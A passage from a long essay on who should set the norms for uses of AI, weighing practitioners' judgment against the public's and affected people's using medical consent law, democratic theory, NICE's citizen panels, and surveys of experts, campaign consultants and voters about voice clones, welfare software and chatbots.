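The court kept the professional standard for matters of medical judgment. Elsewhere it treated custom as evidence of reasonable care but not its definition, as Learned Hand had in the tugboat case. Doctors would have to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding on treatment. They could stay silent in an emergency or when the information would harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse treatment.

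The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test 43 years later. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Women with diabetes have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk. The doctor thought serious injury to the baby very unlikely, expected women who knew of the risk to ask for a caesarean, and believed caesareans were not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, which deprived him of oxygen, and he developed cerebral palsy.

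The Scottish courts applied the Bolam test and rejected Montgomery's claim. Kerr and Reed (2015) gave the main judgment reversing them in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. They agreed that knowing the risks of an operation takes medical expertise, but called it a "non sequitur" to conclude that doctors alone should decide whether to discuss those risks. They argued that how much a doctor tells patients may depend less on medical knowledge than on how much respect the doctor thinks patients deserve. Lady Hale agreed, and thought the obstetrician's view of caesareans looked more like a moral preference for vaginal birth than a purely medical judgment.

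Practitioners' judgments about AI can mix fact and value in the same way, as when a consultant calls a labelled voice clone harmless.

*Montgomery* left technical competence to the profession. Lady Hale noted that a patient can't force a doctor to offer treatment the doctor considers futile. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that professional opinion also determines which alternatives are reasonable enough to mention. In the court's example, a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments rules out six, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion. The doctor must discuss the remaining four but need not mention the others, so the patient makes the final choice from a list the doctor has already narrowed.

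These cases are a useful precedent for AI, but they have limits. One limit is that each patient decides about their own body, whereas thousands of people hear the same campaign advert and can't each set the rule for it. Welfare is closer to medicine, because an agency could let each claimant choose between a quick decision by AI and a slower one by a person. That choice would mean little if few claimants could wait that long for a person.

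The precedent is also limited because judges, not patients, wrote the new rule. They based it mainly on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. The precedent therefore supports writing rules from the point of view of affected people more strongly than it supports letting those people write them.

Neither case decided whether doctors must tell patients about AI. The duty in *Montgomery* covers material risks and reasonable alternatives, so it could apply to a diagnostic tool that sometimes misses tumours. It less obviously applies to software that only takes notes, although most Americans want to know about that too.

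### Uninformed majorities and outvoted minorities

Most people know little about how campaigns or benefits offices use AI, which seems a good reason not to let them set the rules. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats this as a separate boundary problem, since people with a stake in a decision may not know enough to further their own interests by voting on it. The objection weakens the general public's claim more than that of affected people, who often know from experience what a system does to them.

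Defenders of doctors' discretion used to make the same argument about patients. Kerr and Reed replied that patients can now find medical information easily, and that the law should not assume they are incapable of understanding it. They required doctors to explain the risks in terms the patient can follow, and said that a barrage of technical detail and a signed form would not be enough. Practitioners who think the public has misjudged a use of AI could likewise be expected to explain that use. Deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss an issue, can then show whether the explanation changes their minds.

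This reply works better for patients than for voters, because a patient facing surgery has a strong reason to listen, while one voter among millions has little reason to study how campaigns test their adverts.

A well-informed majority can still vote against something a minority needs. Most voters object even to a labelled clone of a candidate's own voice. Many would probably make an exception for someone as ill as Bobby Rush, but a legislature that turned the poll result directly into a ban would take the technology away from candidates who have lost their voices.

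Counting only affected people would still leave a candidate vastly outnumbered by their listeners. One remedy is to give people influence in proportion to how strongly a decision affects them, which Fung and Gray consider a natural reading of the all-affected principle. Someone would then have to measure the effects, and Dahl worried that people who pay more tax could demand more votes on the same grounds.

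Majority rule can have limits. Legislators can write an exemption for people who use AI because of a disability, and courts can enforce rights against popular laws. Goodin (2007) also accepts such limits, since people aren't entitled to vote on one another's private lives merely because those lives affect them.

### What people say and what they do

People often tolerate in practice what they condemn in surveys, as partisans did when they read about their own party using AI deceptively. A practitioner might conclude that the public's objections aren't very serious and that behaviour is the better guide to what people accept.

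Behaviour shows acceptance of an AI use only if people know about it and could have avoided it. Many patients don't know whether their doctors use AI, so keeping their appointments isn't evidence that they approve. People claiming benefits can't apply to a different agency if they object to how theirs uses AI. A voter may back a candidate despite a deepfake because they prefer the candidate's policies overall, and still want the law to forbid the deepfake.

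Sometimes the only way to avoid a system is to give up what it provides. Dong and colleagues warn that people who fear a false accusation of fraud may not apply for benefits at all. An agency that judged its software by people's behaviour would see fewer applications and might wrongly conclude that the software had saved money.

The objection is stronger against survey questions that let people disapprove without giving anything up. The welfare studies partly avoid this problem because participants had to weigh wrongful rejections against shorter waits, and they accepted some loss of accuracy for speed. But the choices were hypothetical, so nobody's benefits depended on their answers.

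### Participation without power

A government or company can consult affected people and then do what it had already planned. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation, described a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein put informing, consulting and placating people in the middle and called them tokenism, because citizens could speak but could not make anyone act on what they said.

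Some definitions of legitimacy make this problem easy to miss. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as an audience's recognition that those in power are using it rightfully. A well-staged consultation might win that recognition without changing any decision. The article also examines whether people know whom to petition when a rule should change. This is a useful check, but officials can ignore the petitions they receive. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* goes further and calls for public bodies that can determine the principles governing AI. It suggests that the public could help draft the documents companies use to train their models, but treats the best arrangement as unsettled.

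A right to appeal may not reassure people either. In the British welfare study, some participants read that claimants could appeal the AI's decision to a public servant. They believed this, but the information had no significant effect on how willing they were to let AI decide.

Tokenism is a reason to give participants more power. *Montgomery* illustrates a modest form of that power, in which a doctor needs the patient's consent to operate but doesn't have to offer every treatment the patient wants. A welfare agency could give claimants voting seats on the board that buys its software, or let a panel of claimants delay a system's use until the agency has tested it for wrongful rejections.

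Claimants disagree with one another, so a few of them on such a panel couldn't speak for all. If the panel could block systems permanently, it might block one that later claimants would have welcomed. Dong and colleagues recommend involving potential claimants in the design of welfare AI. By Arnstein's standard, that would still be tokenism unless the claimants could get the design changed.

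## The case for dividing the question between them

A welfare agency's engineers can estimate how many eligible claimants a system will wrongly reject, but they have no special insight into how many wrongful rejections a shorter wait would justify. Claimants and taxpayers can have a view on that without understanding the software. Several theorists therefore ask which part of a decision belongs to which group, or how to combine the groups' judgments, instead of choosing one group to decide everything.

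### Citizens choose the ends, experts the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a division of labour between citizens and experts since the 1990s. Christiano (2012) argued in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* that citizens control their society as long as they choose its basic aims. These include everything people value for its own sake and the trade-offs they would make when those values conflict. Experts then work out which policies would achieve the aims. Ivanković (2015) wrote in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* that citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civil society groups have prepared.

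Christiano allows that some people may have better moral judgment than others, but assumes that no publicly accepted test can show who they are. Giving one group extra power over aims would therefore look to everyone else like giving that group's interests extra weight.

Experts might still pursue their own aims. Christiano relies on four safeguards against this. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) calls them solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions. Citizens can rely more on experts who share their background and politics. People who understand part of a field can explain it to others, as when an economist briefs a policy analyst, who briefs a journalist. Experts allied with rival parties look for each other's mistakes. Experts who prove incompetent or unfaithful lose their reputations and posts.

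Election campaigns have some of these safeguards. Rival consultants have a strong incentive to expose each other's deceptions, and political reporters understand the work well enough to explain it. Sanctions are much weaker, since there is no known public case of the AAPC disciplining a member over AI. Solidarity may even do harm, because a consultant and a loyal supporter can both want to win with an advert that misleads voters.

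Prijić-Samaržija objected that the safeguards could work perfectly without citizens knowing it, leaving them to trust experts blindly. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State*, accepted this criticism, agreeing that citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence. He replied that the safeguards can also serve as alarms, since people can notice that scientists have disowned a theory even if they can't judge the theory themselves. AAPC's complaints process would make a poor alarm because it is confidential.

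Ivanković raises a different problem, which is that framing can change which aims people endorse. Voters might react differently to "an AI imitation of a candidate" and "an audio version of a candidate's article", even if both phrases describe the same advert. Christiano largely agrees, but expects debate between opponents to reduce the opportunities for manipulation. That expectation seems reasonable for a well-publicized dispute, but less so for a technical rule that only the industry watches closely.

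### Whether a labelled clone is deceptive

A consultant quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *How Political Pros Are Thinking About AI Right Now* described an advert in which a clone of a man's voice read an op-ed he had written. The voice was labelled as AI-generated in what the consultant called "100-point font". The advert still set off "a bit of a firestorm", though the consultant was pleased with the free coverage.

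On Christiano's model, citizens might decide that campaigns should not deceive voters and leave experts to determine which adverts do. But whether an advert is deceptive is partly a question of values. Researchers could play a labelled AI clone of a candidate's voice to a random sample of voters, then ask whether the candidate recorded the statement and holds the opinion it expresses. If 10% wrongly thought the recording was real but nearly everyone identified the candidate's opinion correctly, someone would still have to judge whether that counts as deception.

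A consultant and a voter could both accept those figures and still disagree about whether the advert is honest. The consultant could call it honest because listeners learned the candidate's real position, while the voter could call it deceptive because one listener in ten wrongly believes a recording took place. Further testing won't resolve this, because they disagree about which false beliefs matter and how many people an advert may mislead.

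The division of labour can still work if each group answers a different part of the question. Citizens or their representatives would decide which false beliefs count and how many misled listeners are too many. Researchers would measure what listeners believe, and consultants would advise on how to make a label noticeable. The consultants would have no special authority over the measurements, because professionals were poor at predicting which campaign messages persuade people.

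The most serious objection to this approach is that whoever classifies a question as technical has already decided who rules on it. AAPC (2023) defined a deepfake partly by whether its maker intends to deceive. Under that definition, listeners' beliefs matter only as evidence of intent, and consultants know far more than voters about their own intentions. Voters might have preferred a definition based on an advert's effects, but the association wrote the definition without them and so had no need to overrule them.

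Doctors benefited from a similar classification until *Montgomery*, because the Bolam test treated warnings about risk as part of medical technique.

Defenders of the division can reply that classifying a question is partly a choice of aims, so citizens and the officials who answer to them should have the final say over the classification. They can also require experts to separate findings from judgments. A researcher would then report that 10% of listeners thought the recording was real, without concluding that the advert "is not deceptive".

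This reply only partly solves the problem. Outsiders often can't see that a technical standard contains a value judgment until someone with inside knowledge points it out, and even then changing the standard can take a long time. *Montgomery* came 58 years after the jury's verdict against Bolam. A division between ends and means therefore needs a court, legislature or other independent body that people can ask to reclassify a question.

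### How NICE divided the work

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to offer, has used a version of this division. Its expert committees assess how well treatments work and whether they are worth their cost. Those assessments also depend on moral choices, such as whether to produce the most health for the money or share resources more equally.

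In 2002 NICE announced a Citizens Council to advise it on such choices. *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients* (Gulland, 2002) describes a plan for 30 members of the public, paid £150 a day, to meet for three days twice a year. They would discuss "generic" issues and have no say in decisions about individual treatments. NICE later replaced ten members, chosen by lot, to preserve the Council's outsider perspective.

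One of the Council's reports dealt with the conflict between efficiency and equity. NICE published its conclusion that several values based on fairness, including a right to health, should apply across public health, healthcare and social care. Expert committees still had to decide what those values meant for a particular drug.

The Council was only advisory, so its views did not bind the experts. Patients' representatives attacked it as a "toothless tiger" before it had met, and the head of the Patients Association called it a token gesture. It would also count as tokenism by Sherry Arnstein's standard.

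According to *Citizens at the Centre*, a book on public participation in healthcare, NICE was at first unsure what to do with the Council's reports, but found ways to use the first four to develop its thinking and practice. The book nevertheless describes those four reports as disappointing as an account of the values that ordinary citizens had set out and reconciled through discussion.

That is a problem for Christiano's model as well as for the Council. Christiano requires citizens' aims to be reasonably definite and to include trade-offs, because experts can't follow an instruction just to value both efficiency and fairness. Making the Council's advice binding would not have helped if it was too vague to apply.

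NICE now seeks the public's views on moral and social questions through a programme called NICE Listens. In late 2023 the programme asked 56 people how NICE should prioritize topics for its guidance. They spent 14 hours on the question over five workshops in Plymouth, London, Preston and Birmingham. NICE proposed six factors as a starting point: health and care need, available evidence, effects on the health system, cost, health inequalities and environmental sustainability.

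Participants need something to start from, and a list of factors may well have produced more usable answers than an open discussion would have. But the list also gave NICE considerable influence over the result, because the institute chose both the question and the first set of considerations. A consultants' association can influence a debate about AI in much the same way by defining "deepfake".

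NICE also distinguishes the general public from the people its guidance affects. It uses NICE Listens to learn what the public values, and has a different strategy for involving people and communities in developing particular guidance. This gives some recognition to both groups' claims. Taxpayers fund the health service and have an interest in its priorities, and patients know what living with a condition or treatment is like.

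An agency could use a similar arrangement for campaign AI, asking a random sample of voters how much deception they would tolerate and asking consultants to draft a workable label. Candidates who have lost their voices could then comment on the draft. Unlike NICE, the agency would be regulating political speech, so it would also need protection from the party in power.

### Giving each group a weight

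Another approach is to let both groups judge the whole question and then combine their answers. If the practitioners' share of the weight is *w*, a number between 0 and 1, the result is:

combined net rating = *w* × practitioners' net + (1 − *w*) × public's net

Consultants gave the disclosed voice clone a net rating of +8 in AAPC's 2026 survey. Greenwood reports that 80% of voters found a disclosed clone unacceptable, so at most 20% found it acceptable, and the voters' net rating was −60 or lower.

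With equal weights, the combined rating is at best 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−60) = −26. For it to reach zero, the consultants' weight *w* must be at least 60/68, or about 88%, the value at which *w* × 8 equals (1 − *w*) × 60. They would need more if some voters were unsure. Without disclosure, no weighting reaches zero, because both groups' net ratings are negative.

The result also depends on which consultants answer the survey. Daily AI users rated the disclosed clone at +24, so they would need only about 71% of the weight (60/84) to bring the combined rating to zero. Less frequent users rated it at −13, so no amount of weight on their ratings would do so.

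The result is very different for AI-written fundraising messages. Consultants' net rating for AI-drafted fundraising emails was at least +50 in the association's 2025 survey. Voters' net rating for undisclosed AI-written emails and texts is −2 at best, since 51% found them unacceptable. At those ratings, consultants would need only about 4% of the weight (2/52) for the combined rating to break even. If 10% of voters were unsure, the voters' rating would be −12 and consultants would need about 19%. With disclosure, the voters' rating could be as high as +8.

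These calculations are only illustrative, because the surveys asked consultants and voters different questions, and the two fundraising surveys were more than a year apart.

Weighting each group's judgments by its stake has some support in moral philosophy. In John Broome's theory, fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk about aligning AI with human values, applies this theory to cases in which people disagree about values and have claims of different strengths. Like the all-affected principle, this approach could justify giving more influence to the people a use of AI affects most.

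Consultants' stake seems too small to justify giving them 88% of the weight on the cloned voice. They might lose some business and a useful technique, but an election affects how a government treats everyone who lives under it. The candidate has a stronger individual claim than the consultant, especially if the candidate can no longer speak clearly.

Averaging also ignores how strongly people feel. AAPC let its members rate uses as "very" or "somewhat" unethical, but a net rating counts both answers as disapproval. Mild irritation among many voters could outweigh a severe loss to a few candidates. Averaging intensity scores instead of approval shares would help, but people would have a reason to exaggerate once they knew their scores would determine the rule.

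An average also doesn't determine what the rule should be. A legislature could respond to a rating of −26 by banning cloned voices, requiring a larger label or doing nothing. The best reply is to use the formula to test arguments rather than to write rules. Anyone who wants consultants' opinion to prevail on the disclosed clone has to explain why voters should have less than about an eighth of the weight. For fundraising emails, a much more modest claim for professional judgment might be enough.

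### Limits that no group may vote away

No weighting should let a majority silence its opponents or let a profession authorize fraud. Philosophers distinguish internal limits on democratic authority from external ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An internal limit comes from the democratic process itself or from the principles that justify it. For example, a majority that takes away its opponents' right to speak undermines the reason for obeying its decisions. An external limit comes from some other value, such as bodily integrity, which can outweigh the reasons for obeying an otherwise democratic decision.

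The choice of theory affects how much speech is protected. On one view, the limits cover only what democracy needs to function, which includes political speech but not art with no political content. On this view, an AI parody of a senator would be protected, but an AI-generated love song might not be. Christiano's view is broader. He bases democracy on the principle that a society must publicly treat its members as equals, and argues that the same principle supports liberal rights in general and a guaranteed economic minimum.

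The rule against fraud limits what voters can approve as well as what speakers can do. A 2024 robocall harmed the democratic process by using a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. Even if almost every consultant and most voters had approved of the call, it would still have been illegitimate to trick the remaining voters out of taking part.

Limits can also protect a group that loses every vote. Christiano calls such a group a persistent minority and argues that constantly losing undermines democracy's authority over it, even if the majority means well. Benefit claimants could become such a minority if taxpayers repeatedly outvoted them on welfare software. A guaranteed right to have a person review a rejected claim would protect them without giving them control of the whole system.

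But people disagree about rights too. A voter may claim a right not to be misled, while a campaign claims a right to publish its candidate's words in any form. A judge usually has to decide between them, and so becomes another expert with power over the public. Defenders can answer that judges have to give reasons and that other courts can reverse them. Christiano can add that his limits rest on the same equality that gives the majority its authority, so enforcing them does not simply replace the majority's values with a judge's.

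These limits leave most of the decision open for an advert that uses a labelled clone of a willing candidate. The advert is not clearly fraudulent, and banning it would restrict political speech. A rule about the size of its label would be easier to defend than a ban, and voters and consultants could reasonably argue about the details.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

AI developers face this problem when they decide how a model should behave towards people with conflicting interests. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite widely differing moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral principles.

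In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject two common views, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They consider both incomplete, because a system may affect several parties with conflicting interests, and they think both have the wrong kind of justification. In their view, developers should be able to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, using principles that come from a fair process.

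A voice-cloning tool that only follows its user's intentions will do what a political campaign wants without considering the listeners. Telling the tool to be helpful doesn't specify whom it should help, and telling it to be honest doesn't settle whether a labelled imitation is honest. Gabriel and Keeling's approach would start from the competing claims. The candidate wants to reach voters, listeners want to know what they are hearing, and an opponent wants control over their own voice.

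One possible fair principle would allow a voice clone only if the speaker agrees, the words are genuine and the label is hard to miss. People could test this principle using the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", by asking whether they would accept it without knowing whether they would be the candidate, the opponent or a listener. They would have a reason to permit some cloning, because they might be a candidate with a damaged voice, and a reason to require consent, because they might be the opponent.

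One objection is that a theorist could always claim that the 80% of voters who rejected a disclosed clone would accept it under fairer conditions, and so use hypothetical agreement to ignore actual people. Defenders can reply by holding a real process, such as a deliberative poll, and accepting the result even if they predicted a different one. But someone must still decide who takes part and what counts as a fair process, so the approach cannot entirely avoid the dispute about authority.

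### Judging a use by its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, developed to explain privacy, divides the question by setting instead of by group. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Those norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and what conditions are attached to it. For example, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor expects confidentiality. AI software that records the appointment may add a technology company as a recipient, which changes the flow even if the doctor's notes contain the same facts.

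Nissenbaum's theory fits the cloned voice less well. A candidate who lets a campaign clone his voice has agreed to that use of his recordings, and the listeners' complaint is not about their own information. To cover their complaint, one has to extend the theory from flows of information to practices in general, and ask whether a use of AI serves the purpose of its setting. The same tool might then be welcome in a hospital, where it lets a patient who can no longer speak talk to relatives, but unwelcome in an attack advert.

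Critics worry that this approach favours existing customs, which practitioners often created. A consultant could, for example, present the clone as a small step beyond the hired actor. Nissenbaum replies that established norms have only a presumption in their favour. A new practice can override them if it better serves the setting's purposes and wider moral values, and the same standards can count against an old custom.

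People can still disagree about what the purposes are. AAPC's Julie Sweet described the goal as winning a majority. That is a campaign's purpose, but elections exist so that voters can choose who governs them. Knowing what helps a candidate win gives consultants no special authority to decide what elections are for.

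## Whether the gap comes from knowledge, interests or values

Consultants may accept a labelled voice clone more readily than voters because they know more about it, because they earn money from it, or because they care less about what voters object to. The explanation affects whose judgment should count. If voters object because they misunderstand how campaigns use AI, accurate information should bring them closer to the consultants, and a rule based on those objections might soon look mistaken. If consultants are permissive because they profit, the gap should be widest on the uses that earn them the most, and lawmakers should discount their judgment of those uses. If the two groups value honesty or authenticity differently, the gap should persist even as both learn more.

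Practitioners may also lack relevant knowledge. Campaign professionals did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade people, so exchanging information might change the professionals' minds as well as voters'.

### Seeing different risks, or weighing them differently

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as AI deciding on medical treatments or writing news on its own. They judged how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%.

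| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2% | +12.7% |
| Risk | +19.3% | +34.7% |
| Benefit | +15.3% | −5.2% |
| Overall value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

The public could have given AI a lower overall value for two reasons. They may see more risk and less benefit in it, or they may see the same risks and benefits but count the risks more heavily. To estimate how heavily each group counts them, Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation to each group's answers. With overall value as V, perceived risk as R and perceived benefit as B, all on a scale from −1 to +1, the equations are:

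experts: V = −0.101 − 0.195R + 0.623B

public: V = −0.036 − 0.361R + 0.703B

The public gives risk nearly twice as much weight as the experts do, which Brauner and colleagues treat as one of their main findings. They do not work out how much of the gap in overall value this difference explains, but it can be calculated from their published figures by putting each group's average perceptions into both groups' equations.

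The public's average perceptions were R = 0.347 and B = −0.052. At those values, the public's equation gives −0.036 − 0.125 − 0.037 ≈ −0.20, close to their actual rating. The experts' equation also gives −0.101 − 0.068 − 0.032 ≈ −0.20.

| | With the public's perceptions | With the experts' perceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Public's equation | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Experts' equation | −0.20 | −0.04 |

An expert who saw as much risk and as little benefit as the average member of the public would rate AI just as low. Members of the public who shared the experts' perceptions would rate it slightly higher than the experts do. The average gap therefore comes from different perceptions of risk and benefit, and hardly at all from different ways of weighing them.

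When the experts' equation is applied to the public's perceptions, its lighter weight on risk raises the rating by about 0.06, but its lower starting point (−0.101 instead of −0.036) lowers the rating by about as much. Brauner and colleagues also fitted equations to the average ratings of the 71 scenarios instead of to individual people. There, the experts' equation gives −0.28 at the public's perceptions, so the experts' weighting again fails to explain why they are more positive.

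The two groups differ more on perceived benefit than on perceived risk, and both give benefit more weight. Benefit therefore accounts for between 72% and 81% of the effect of their different perceptions, depending on which group's equation one uses.

Better information may not close the gap, because a judgment that something is useful can depend on values as well as facts. In one scenario, AI created valuable works of art that people trade for money. The experts rated its benefit at +4% and the public at −38%. The two groups may disagree about what art is for, and no fact about the software could settle that disagreement.

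People may also decide they dislike AI and then describe it as risky and useless. Among the public, those who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), while the link was much weaker among the experts (−0.30). Brauner and colleagues suggest that people adjust the two judgments to keep them consistent. If they do, their perceptions partly result from their opinion of AI, and correcting the perceptions might not change the opinion.

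The averages also hide cases in which the experts were more negative. They gave lower ratings than the public did to AI that supervises people's behaviour in public (−51% against −22%), favours certain groups (−59% against −33%) and writes news on its own (−39% against −23%). Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so these figures are rough. Still, knowing more about AI may make people stricter about some uses of it. Across all 71 scenarios, the two groups' ratings of overall value correlated at 0.86, so they largely agreed on which developments would be better or worse.

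The experts were a convenience sample. The researchers wrote to about 450 people, including their own contacts and recent authors in the field, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 they kept, 93 were men, 77 were from Germany, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Some of the gap may therefore reflect age or sex rather than expertise, especially since male experts in Pew's paired surveys were more optimistic than female experts. The experts in this sample also study AI for a living, which is different from using it to treat patients or make adverts.

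### What makes a use of AI acceptable

Some common objections to AI are not about risk or benefit, such as the complaint that a cloned voice is dishonest. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such objections matter separately from risk and benefit. They gave 589 Americans 12 items each from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI. Participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each item: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. They then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

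The researchers used the share of people ticking each of the five qualities to predict each item's average rating, based on the pattern in the other 99 items. The five qualities together explained 91.4% of the variation, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. The other three therefore improve the prediction considerably, so a consultant who shows that a technique is safe and useful has not answered every objection to it.

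Of these qualities, benefit had the largest effect when people judged personal uses of AI. When they judged uses by organizations, unnaturalness and dishonesty had the largest effects, and the effect of benefit was not statistically significant. If campaign adverts follow the same pattern, explaining how AI helps a campaign would do little to win voters over.

This might also help explain why disclosure barely reduces voters' objections to a cloned voice. A label can make the clone less dishonest, but it doesn't address the objection that the clone is unnatural. This is conjecture, because the list didn't include a campaign's cloned voice. A pollster could test it by asking voters which of the five qualities they see in such a voice.

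People might call a use dishonest simply because they have already decided it is unacceptable. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues compared people who found a use acceptable with people who found it unacceptable. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69), and agreed somewhat less about which were more dishonest (0.59) or more unnatural (0.55). They hardly agreed about which were more beneficial (0.20). When the researchers averaged the two groups' perceptions, so that neither group could skew the result, the five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variation. That is a strong result for such a strict test, but the drop from 91.4% means the objection may be partly right.

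The low agreement on benefit fits the German results, in which perceived benefit accounted for most of the gap between experts and the public. People who reject a use mostly don't recognize what it is good for, which suggests that perceived benefit is part of the disagreement and not simply a cause of it. If benefit were a fact that one side had missed, they should still be able to recognize it while rejecting the use.

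### Whether knowledge or experience changes minds

Research on what people know about AI doesn't clearly show that ignorance causes opposition. Among the earlier studies that Brauner and colleagues review, Crockett and colleagues (2020) compared computer science students with the general public and concluded that education increases trust in AI and lowers perceived risk. Novozhilova and colleagues (2024) also found that people more familiar with AI trusted it more. But Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people who knew more about ChatGPT, or had more education, tended to see AI as riskier. Technical training may make people comfortable with AI while general knowledge makes them alert to its failures, which would reconcile these results. The studies can't confirm this because they measured different kinds of knowledge.

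Experience of using AI is more consistently linked with acceptance. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, people with more personal experience of AI were more accepting overall. The correlation was 0.22, so experience accounts for about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people. People with experience of a particular use were more accepting of that use, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organizational ones. They also saw more benefit and less dishonesty in it, and the five qualities accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance.

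Among campaign consultants, too, those who use AI every day are more permissive than their colleagues. They may have learned from practice that the tools do less harm than they feared. They may have taken up AI early because they already approved of it. Or their business may depend on it, making them reluctant to call their own work unethical. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three would produce the same figures.

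Random assignment can separate the effects of knowledge, interests and values. Margalit and Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers for paid online tasks, randomly gave them either a human manager or an algorithm that assigned their work, and surveyed their attitudes in three waves. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, the algorithm affected the workers' job satisfaction and performance, but neither good nor bad experiences with it changed their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education.

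Information affected the workers' attitudes to AI more than experience did. Some of their tasks exposed them to favourable or unfavourable material about AI, which changed their attitudes significantly even when it contradicted their earlier opinions or what had just happened to them at work. Margalit and Raviv take this as a promising sign for public input into AI policy, but it also means that whoever chooses the information can influence the result.

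The experiment counts against the idea that mere contact with AI makes people accept it in public life. It is less direct evidence about the consultants, because the workers took orders from an algorithm for a short time, whereas a consultant chooses a tool, uses it for months and learns what it can do. The workers also gave their views on government rather than on the kind of work they had been doing.

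Self-interest seems a poor explanation for the public's side of the gap. University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* describes mid-2023 research in which people supported policies that protect others from the effects of AI, even when they expected to gain from AI themselves. The researchers warn that this may change as people learn who wins and who loses. Self-interest can't fully explain the practitioners' side either, since two thirds of consultants want more regulation of the tools they use. But an ad maker could sincerely want a law against malicious deepfakes and still be too lenient about the labelled clones that clients pay for.

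### What happens when people deliberate

Deliberative polls test the knowledge explanation more directly, because they show whether people change their minds once they are better informed. In October 2023 Meta, which makes AI chatbots, held one with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A control group of another 1,108 people answered the same two surveys but did not deliberate.

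The participants spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. They read arguments for and against proposals, talked in small groups by video, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. The table shows the percentage who supported selected statements before and after.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |
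| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| They should do so if the user is informed and can delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Chatbots should identify themselves with every answer | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| They should do so when the user first registers | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |
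| People may use AI in their relationships without the other person knowing | 35 → 29 | 21 → 18 | 16 → 19 | 26 → 26 |

The participants did learn about AI. For example, the share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 34% to 50%. Participants also became more positive about AI in general, as the knowledge explanation predicts. But in all four countries, learning more made them less supportive of using people's conversations without telling them, and more supportive of using conversations with the person's knowledge and control.

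Some of this change would have happened without deliberation. On a scale from 0 to 10, American participants' support for uninformed use fell by 0.97 points, about 0.6 points more than in the control group. Deliberation changed some opinions but left most roughly where they were. Across 36 questions in four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant, when about seven would be expected by chance. In the United States, opinions changed significantly on only four of the 36 questions.

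After deliberating, far fewer participants in Germany, Spain and the United States wanted a chatbot to identify itself with every answer. Practitioners might welcome this change, since consultants complain that disclosure rules require too many notices. Most of those who changed their minds wanted the chatbot to identify itself periodically or at registration instead, and in every country no more than 5% of participants ended up thinking disclosure unnecessary.

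Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used chatbots with people who had not. The non-users were generally more cautious at the start, and the gaps usually narrowed as both groups' views moved towards each other. If the gaps came only from non-users' lack of knowledge, most of the change should have come from them. That users' views moved as well suggests they had something to learn from non-users. The comparison is imperfect because some non-users tried a chatbot between the two surveys.

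The forum's participants were probably more open to AI, or at least more curious about it, than most people. YouGov recruited them from its opt-in panels, and only 9.4% of the people it first interviewed took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this kind of weighting can't correct for participants being unusually willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

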